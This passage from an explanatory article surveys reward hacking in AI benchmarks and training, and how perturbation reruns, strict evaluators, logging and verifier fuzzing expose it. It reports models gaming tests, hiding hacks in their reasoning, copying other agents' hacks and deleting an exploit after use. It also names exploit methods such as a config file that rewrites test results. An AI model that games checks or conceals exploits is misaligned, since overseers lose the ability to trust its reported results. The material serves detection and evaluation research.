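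The researchers found the hack by reading the programs. Genuine programs reached at most about 0.01 and hacked ones typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program above 0.015. This filter is easy to apply, but it would also discard a genuine breakthrough, which is what such a search is meant to find.

### The BenchJack audit

The cases so far were found one at a time, after someone noticed a strange score. Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley looked for the flaws directly. They reviewed known incidents, sorted the causes into eight classes, and built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores submissions, lists the flaws it finds, and writes an exploit meant to get the highest score without solving any task. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information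 and actions available to a model in a real run.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them. They scored below 90 percent only on AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task.

The numbers in press coverage differ because they come from an earlier audit. Buntz reported in an April 2026 headline that six of eight benchmarks had reached 100 percent with no tasks solved. His text gives 100 percent for five and roughly 100 for a sixth, and a chart shows about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld. OSWorld is among the nine near-perfect results in the later paper.

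SWE-bench Verified applies the agent's patch in a container and runs the project's tests there. Before running the tests, it restores the known test files but leaves any other files the agent has added. The testing tool automatically loads a certain kind of configuration file, and nine lines in such a file can change every reported result to a pass. This exploit would still work if all the tests were replaced, because it changes each result after the test has run.

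The table groups seven of the eight classes by what the exploit depends on. The eighth, excessive permissions, mostly makes the others easier to exploit. The entries in the last column follow from the dependency, and the audit did not measure them.

| Flaw | What the score depends on | A change that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and scorer share an environment | Files or processes that the agent can alter | Score in a fresh environment |
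| The answer is within the agent's reach | The stored answer | Remove the answer and rerun the agent |
| The scorer executes submitted content | Code that runs inside the scorer | Run the submission in an isolated process |
| The scorer trusts output that the submission can alter | The altered output | Have the scorer compare raw results itself |
| Text matching is weak, or the scoring rules have gaps | A missing check | Add the check |
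| A submission contains text that misleads a language-model judge | The planted text | Remove the text and judge again |

In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaws included a shared environment or misplaced trust in output. These flaws tend to affect every task, and exploiting them takes no reasoning about any particular task. Gaps in scoring rules were also common, but they usually had to be exploited case by case.

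The audit measures what an attacker could do, because BenchJack is designed to cheat and has access to the benchmark's code. A hackable share of 100 percent therefore doesn't mean that models have cheated or that published scores are false.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits scored close to zero on the patched versions. But when BenchJack searched for new exploits, only four of the patches had cut the hackable share by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable. So when an exploit fails on a patched benchmark, this shows only that the patch blocked that exploit, as William Punch's physicists found with their carbon atoms.

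The four benchmarks that held up shared features such as strong isolation and deterministic scoring. Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought all four below 10 percent, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero within three rounds. BenchJack ran every attack, so a different attacker might still find exploits in the two that reached zero.

### Strict and leaky evaluators

Changing the harness is another way to perturb a single submission. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) scored every program with two evaluators. The "leaky" one puts the submitted files in a folder with the tests and runs a standard testing tool, much as many coding benchmarks do. The "strict" one loads the program in an isolated process, calls the required function on the same test inputs, and compares the returned values with the expected ones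 as text.

Hu and colleagues studied three mechanisms from Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. That study found that reinforcement learning can bring out such hacks from what a model already knows about testing environments. A submission can end the test run early with a signal of success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that changes the reported results. All three fail on the strict evaluator because ending early leaves no value to compare, the evaluator compares text instead of using the object's definition of equality, and it never loads the configuration file.

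Hu and colleagues label a submission a confirmed hack only if it has one of the mechanisms in its code, passes the leaky evaluator, and fails the strict one.

| Mechanism in the code | Leaky evaluator | Strict evaluator | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | Fail | Confirmed hack |
| Yes | Pass | Pass | The mechanism may be unnecessary because the solution is correct |
| No | Pass | Fail | Unclear |
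| No | Pass | Pass | A genuine solution, or an exploit of another kind |

The third row is there because the strict evaluator can reject a program for reasons unrelated to the three mechanisms. For example, a program might return 1.0 where the expected answer is 1. Python treats them as equal, but they differ as text unless the evaluator converts them to a common form. A researcher who relied on the strict evaluator alone would record a false alarm. Finding the mechanism in the code isn't enough either, since that code may never run or may not affect the result.

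The rule identifies known hacks precisely but doesn't detect others. Hu and colleagues trained four small open models on hard programming problems, rewarding them for passing the leaky evaluator. When the prompt described the mechanisms, the leaky pass rate rose in all four while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. In a second setup, the models learned about the testing environment only from documents in earlier training, and hacking emerged again. The two Qwen models passed the strict evaluator some of the time in this setup, mainly by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The strict evaluator can't detect hard-coding because it uses the same inputs as the leaky one. Held-out tests can, but they would miss a rewritten report, so neither perturbation detects both kinds of exploit.

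Monitoring a model's reasoning, which worked for METR, would have missed many of these hacks. The reasoning hid or disguised nearly all of the confirmed hacks in the two models that mostly ended the test run early, and about 30 percent of those in the Qwen models.

Agreement between several agents is also weak evidence if the agents share code. Hu and colleagues showed other models passing submissions in which a trained agent had used the configuration file on other tasks. After three examples, 52 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, and after ten, 85 percent were. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 percent. Hacked submissions could also survive when a system combined the candidates of several agents. Fewer hacks got through when a separate agent reviewed the code, but the reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

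### Clean environments and logs

Scoring a submission in a separate environment removes any advantage an agent gained by altering its own workspace. This matters more as training grows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes over 100 million attempts generated in four weeks of reinforcement learning. An exploit that turned up once in a million attempts would have appeared about 100 times, and training would have reinforced it each time it earned a reward.

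A clean environment doesn't stop an exploit that is part of the submission. The SWE-bench configuration file is in the patch, so it would end up in the new environment too. The harness also has to reject files that the task doesn't call for, or compute the verdict in a process that submitted code can't reach.

Logging an agent's actions removes the need to infer an exploit from its score. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants decoy files, such as a hidden solution and readable tests, in the 89 tasks of a version of Terminal-Bench, and software records every time an agent reads or writes one. Each record is a real access, but the agent may not have used what it read, and the method misses hacks that don't touch a decoy. The paper therefore treats its rates as a lower bound on reward hacking.

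*BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 agent runs it studied, and 80 of those runs contained more than one episode. Inspecting a benchmark before running any agents can reveal which exploits are possible. But some agents tried to use workspace features that the verifier ignored, which had no effect on the score, and distinguishing these attempts from successful exploits required records of what happened inside the verifier. Static inspection also has trouble with agents that remove evidence of their exploits. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that deleted its exploit after running it.

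The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often 13 models took shortcuts such as skipping verification steps or tampering with the functions that evaluate them. Rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek model trained heavily with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, from the same family but without that training, had a rate of 0.6 percent. Hardening the environments cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88 percent, without reducing the number of correct answers. This suggests the models mostly did not need the shortcuts to succeed.

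### Fuzzing the verifier before training

Fuzzing a verifier means altering the submissions while keeping the harness fixed. For *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray wrote a deliberately buggy verifier and a strict one for each of three tasks: arithmetic, JSON commands to other software, and short programs. He tested each pair on the same altered answers, whose correctness he already knew, with ten random seeds.

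| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the buggy verifier | Accepted by the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| JSON commands | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Short programs | 100 | 56% | 0% |

Unlike in the earlier cases, each seed here drew a new sample of altered answers. The false acceptance rate hardly varied, with 95 percent confidence intervals at most 3.4 points wide. A flaw this stable would survive any number of reruns, and training would keep finding it.

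Ray also added the missing checks one at a time to see which ones mattered. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 100 to 28. A check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all. For JSON commands, checking the values in each command helped most, cutting false acceptances from 374 to 187. The short programs needed hidden tests and a check that no longer accepted printed text as proof of a correct result.

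A search that could only submit answers from a fixed pool and see whether they were rewarded found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on JSON commands. A simple optimizer that kept and mutated high-scoring answers reached an average reward of 0.97 on arithmetic with the buggy verifier, but only 15 percent of its answers were correct according to the strict verifier. When the strict verifier set the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and 76 percent of the answers were correct.

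The zeros in the last column of the table are less impressive than they look. Ray chose the bugs and wrote both the strict verifiers and the altered answers, so the strict verifiers already covered these cases. The tasks are also tiny, and the optimization did not use a language model.

His tests of existing tools are a better guide to practice. An open-source math checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and all 10 mentioned the correct value without marking it as the final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on what the developer wants to count as an answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. A JSON validator also accepted none of its 80 wrong cases, but it could not parse any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it would reject a well-formed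 command with the wrong content.

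## How to run the test and how it can mislead

A check can return a reassuring number without checking anything, like the JSON validator in Ray's tests that couldn't parse its cases. This can happen with perturbation tests too, because each rerun depends on code that changes the evaluator and code that computes the new score. A bug in either can make a fragile result look robust, or the reverse.

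### Bugs in the rerun

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented such bugs in their own work. They wanted to know whether five safety benchmarks for language models measure what they claim to. They edited the questions in ways that should change a model's answer and in ways that should not, such as relabeling the answer options, and compared how far the score moved. They ran two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 questions from each benchmark and logged every fault they found in their pipeline. The faults fell into five classes:

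- The edit never reaches the scorer. The team had updated one program to use the new option labels, but the scorer built its prompts in a separate file and ignored them. On two benchmarks, this edit changed nothing in any question.
- The code that extracts answers fails. On the TruthfulQA benchmark it could read only 44 percent of Qwen's answers and counted the rest as wrong, so an edit that changed the model's phrasing also changed its score.
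- The scorer breaks the benchmark's own rules. Mistral scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, which looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that it almost always preferred the stereotyped sentence.
- The error bars treat the original and edited scores as unrelated samples, although both come from the same questions.
- The researcher misjudges what the score ought to do. A fair model should give the same answer on the BBQ benchmark when the demographic groups are swapped, so a statistic that rewards large changes can't distinguish a fair model from a broken benchmark.

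The first fault is the most dangerous for someone testing an optimizer's result, because if the perturbation was never applied, an exploit looks exactly like a genuine solution.

Fixing one bug can create another. While fixing the first bug, Li and colleagues changed the scorer for a toxic-text benchmark so that it looked for two particular answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common category, and the score didn't change at all under harmless edits. The team discovered the new bug only by reading the raw probabilities. After all the repairs, the verdict was different for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

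Six checks help keep the test from misleading the researcher. She confirms that the edits reach the scorer, that the original score beats guessing, that harmless edits move the score enough to serve as a baseline, and that the error bar calculation keeps each pair of scores together. She also states whether the score should change or stay the same, and for every bug she fixes, she adds a test that fails when the bug is present.

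None of the ten combinations earned the top grade, "confirmatory". Three were ineligible, three relied on scorers that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two were exploratory. No combination could have earned the top grade, because it required passing all six checks and the last two were only proposals. Some of the limits are also lenient. For example, a combination can pass the first check even if up to a fifth of the edits have no effect. The study covered two models, five benchmarks and one prompt template, so it shows that such bugs occur but not how common they are.

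### Perturbations that change the question

Code without bugs can still apply an invalid perturbation. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) checked MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes paraphrases of its math problems. It flagged a paraphrase if all four models tested solved the original but at least three failed the paraphrase. This rule flagged paraphrases in 4 of 129 problem groups. Removing those groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

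Converting their percentages back into counts shows how little separated the models.

| Model | Consistently correct, of 129 groups | After removing 4 groups, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

Each model led the next by a single group, so almost any correction could have changed the order. The flagging rule also penalizes a model when it is the only one to answer correctly. GPT-4o answered three of the four flagged paraphrases correctly while the other models failed. If any of those paraphrases was merely difficult, the audit removed credit that GPT-4o had earned.

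The vote also missed four faulty or ambiguous paraphrases, which Thomas and Thomas found by reading some of the groups themselves. In one problem, Alex weighs 2 less than four times Grace's weight of 125, which makes 498. The garbled paraphrase works out to 998, but the models' answers still matched the original, so the vote didn't flag it.

In their own dataset, 7 of 15 paraphrases that reworded logical connectives were wrong. One started from the true statement that if a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. The paraphrase said the number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. A model that rejected the paraphrase was right, but a researcher who hadn't checked the wording would have counted its answer as a sign of brittleness.

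A change can even make the task impossible. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including one in which pairs of people must cross a river by boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that, with the three-person boat used, this puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, so models were certain to fail at those sizes. The original researchers replied that most models already failed at three pairs, where 11 moves are enough. That supports their claim about an early collapse, but failures on the unsolvable puzzles still don't measure reasoning.

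### A fast walker, step by step

In an invented example, an evolutionary search for four-legged simulated robots returns one that covers 24 meters in ten seconds, while the best earlier design covered about 9. The simulator updates the physics every 5 milliseconds, and the robot's controller acts every 20.

#### Name the suspected dependency

The researcher starts by writing down what the score might depend on. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, lists the test set, the features the candidate can use, the penalties and tie-breakers, and the stopping rule. For the walker, these are the starting pose, the sensors, the energy penalty and the ten-second limit. The simulator's physics also belongs on the list.

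An animation shows the walker's feet dipping below the floor as they land and then springing back out. She suspects that the floor's push adds speed. If so, a shorter timestep should make the feet sink less and slow the walker down.

#### Choose two axes

She varies the physics timestep because it affects the suspected dependency. She keeps the controller acting every 20 milliseconds so that only the physics changes.

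As a control, she varies the compass direction in which the walker starts. This shouldn't matter, because the floor is flat and uniform, the score counts distance in any direction, and the walker can't sense its compass heading. If turning it lowers the score, either the rerun has a bug or the walker depends on something she hasn't thought of. She also logs the timestep that the physics engine actually used, in case her setting never reached the engine.

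#### Add controls

She then adds a known exploit and a known genuine solution. The exploit is a legless block from an earlier search, which shivers across the floor by sinking and bouncing. The genuine solution is a trotting gait that also works on a physical robot. If the block keeps its speed at a shorter timestep, the test can't detect the exploit she suspects. If the trot collapses, the perturbation is too harsh. The trot should be fast and heavily optimized, because a slow, cautious gait would survive almost any perturbation and make false alarms look rarer than they are.

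*Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) uses controls like these to audit scorers that judge descriptions of what people in images are doing. Each of 600 correct descriptions is paired with a rewording that keeps the meaning and an altered version that changes it. The researchers check every altered version by hand, because someone else in the same image may be doing what it describes. They choose thresholds on 200 separate examples.

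If a control fails, the researcher should withhold judgment. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), the scorer failed its validation check, so the study treated the comparisons that relied on it as exploratory. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) excluded two of its six test settings from its main analysis because they failed a false-positive check.

#### Rerun in pairs

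The record of 24 meters may be partly luck, so she first repeats the original evaluation from ten starting poses, which she makes by shifting each joint by up to half a degree. The walker averages 22 meters at the original timestep, and she uses this as her baseline.

She then runs all three candidates from the same ten poses at both timesteps, so the two runs in each pair differ only in timestep. A simulator with exact replay would let her keep both runs identical until just before a suspicious footfall.

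Pairing runs by pose makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the trot's distance has a standard deviation of 1 meter across poses, and a shorter timestep reduces the distance by 0.3 meters. Comparing ten runs at one timestep with ten unrelated runs at the other gives a standard error of about 0.45 meters for the difference, which is larger than the effect. Running the same ten poses at both timesteps gives a standard error of about 0.03 meters if the change in distance has a standard deviation of only 0.1 meters across poses.

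#### Vary the size and plot the score

| Timestep | New walker | Known exploit (block) | Known genuine solution (trot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms (original) | 22.0 m | 11.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 4 ms | 13.9 m | 5.8 m | 8.9 m |
| 2 ms | 7.1 m | 0.6 m | 8.7 m |
| 1 ms | 6.4 m | 0.2 m | 8.6 m |

The trot degrades gracefully. As the timestep shrinks, its distance falls linearly by 0.1 meters per millisecond, toward 8.5 meters. The block's distance falls toward zero. The new walker loses more than a third of its distance at the first small change, but then levels off at around 6 meters. It does walk, though more slowly than the trot, and the floor's push supplies the other 16 meters or so. With only the 5 and 2 millisecond runs, she would have seen a collapse but missed the working gait.

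#### Set the threshold in advance

Before running the new walker, she decides to count a pair as a collapse if the walker covers less than half as far at 2 milliseconds as at 5. All ten pairs meet this definition. If she had chosen the definition after the runs, she could have picked 4 milliseconds, where the walker keeps 63 percent of its distance, and described the decline as gradual.

Tuning thresholds on the test data can also make a detector look better than it is. Shihab and colleagues chose their thresholds by cross-validation on the same 2,156 expert-labeled episodes they used to report precision and recall.

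The choice of statistical test also matters. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made 50 new versions of 100 grade-school math questions by changing details such as names and numbers, then compared each model's 50 scores with its score on the originals. It reports a significant difference for nearly every model. But its test treats the original score as exact, although a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 points on that score. Ivanova and colleagues argued for a test that treats the original and changed questions as two samples. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) analyzed 20 language models individually with a different statistical model and found a significant effect in 8 of them. For the walker, the researcher avoids this problem by measuring the original setting as often as the changed ones.

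### How many reruns are enough

On the axis that shouldn't matter, the walker keeps its speed in all ten compass directions she tries. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true chance of a collapse on each independent rerun is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* reruns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

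*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound for ten reruns is 0.26, so the walker could still collapse in about a quarter of directions. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation for more than 30 cases, as a reminder to surgeons who report never having had a particular complication.

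| Reruns, no collapse | Highest collapse rate at 95% confidence | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The bound applies only to the range of conditions she sampled for the reruns, so reruns in ten compass directions on a flat floor give no information about slopes.

By the same arithmetic, if all ten pairs collapse, as they did when she shortened the timestep, the true rate is at least 74 percent.

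A few controls also give only a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher tests ten known exploits and ten known genuine solutions, and all the exploits collapse while none of the genuine solutions do. The collapse rate could still be as low as 74 percent for exploits and as high as 26 percent for genuine solutions, a likelihood ratio of only 2.9. With a prior of 30 percent, a collapse would then raise the probability of an exploit to 55 percent. With 100 of each and the same perfect results, the worst-case ratio is about 33, and the probability rises to 93 percent. One control of each kind, as in the walker's test, can show that the test works at all but can't measure its error rates.

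Calculated sample sizes can also be too small. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* chose an amount of data that should have been enough to detect contamination (test questions in a model's training data) 80 percent of the time. In all three settings where the paper measured detection directly, the rate was clearly below 80 percent. With 40 percent more data, the rate was still too low in two settings and too close to call in the third.

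### What to do with the result

| Where the score collapses | Likely explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the suspected axis | The candidate depends on the suspected feature | Decide whether the feature belongs to the task. If it doesn't, correct the evaluator, score the candidate again and retrain it |
| Only on the axis that shouldn't matter | A bug in the rerun, or an unsuspected dependency | Check that the change reached the simulator and rerun the controls. If the collapse persists, investigate this axis |
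| On all axes | A fragile candidate, which may be genuine, or perturbations that are too large | Try smaller changes. If it still collapses, retrain it while varying each axis a little |
| On none | A sturdy solution, or an exploit that the axes don't touch | Check that the known exploit collapsed. Then vary another part of the evaluator, inspect the candidate or verify its score independently |
| On any axis, along with the known genuine solution | The perturbation is too harsh or changes the task | Give no verdict, and use a smaller or different perturbation |

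The new walker belongs in the first row. A real floor doesn't add energy to a foot that lands on it, so the push isn't part of the task, and the walker's legitimate score is about 6.4 meters.

Retraining can show whether the walker is still useful. The researcher continues the search from the walker under changed conditions, which she has to choose carefully. If she averages the score over all four timesteps in the table, the exploiting walker gets 12.4 meters and the trot gets 8.8, so the search would keep the exploit. If she scores each candidate by its worst timestep, the trot scores higher, with 8.6 meters to the walker's 6.4. Alternatively, she can drop the coarse timesteps.

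Suppose the retrained walker reaches 9.3 meters with a 1-millisecond timestep. The experimenter should compare this with a fresh search that uses the same number of evaluations. If the fresh search also reaches about 9.3 meters, the original find contributed nothing. If instead the retrained walker reaches 14 meters and the fresh search doesn't, the exploit led to a better gait. The retrained walker must then be tested as a new candidate, since it may exploit another flaw.

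Go-Explore's second phase turned brittle recordings into working policies, which is a reason not to give up after one failed attempt. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general method that works on a single solution or a whole collection. The method evaluates each solution many times, then tests slightly altered copies and moves towards those that perform well and behave as intended. On a standard optimization problem and two simulated robot tasks, it improved the quality and variety of the collections by at least 50 percent. However, it targets random variation, and a timestep exploit can be perfectly repeatable.

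A result that survives perturbation on every axis also needs a follow-up. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool that perturbs the inputs of language-model judges, warns that a judge can be stable under every perturbation and still apply the wrong criteria.

For some problems, researchers can replace the rerun with a proof. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. The search used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors an optimizer might exploit. The researchers therefore rounded the final solution to fractions and recomputed the bound in exact arithmetic, replacing each logarithm with a fraction rounded so that it could only weaken the bound. The result doesn't depend on numerical error, so there is no need to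 rerun the calculation at different precisions.
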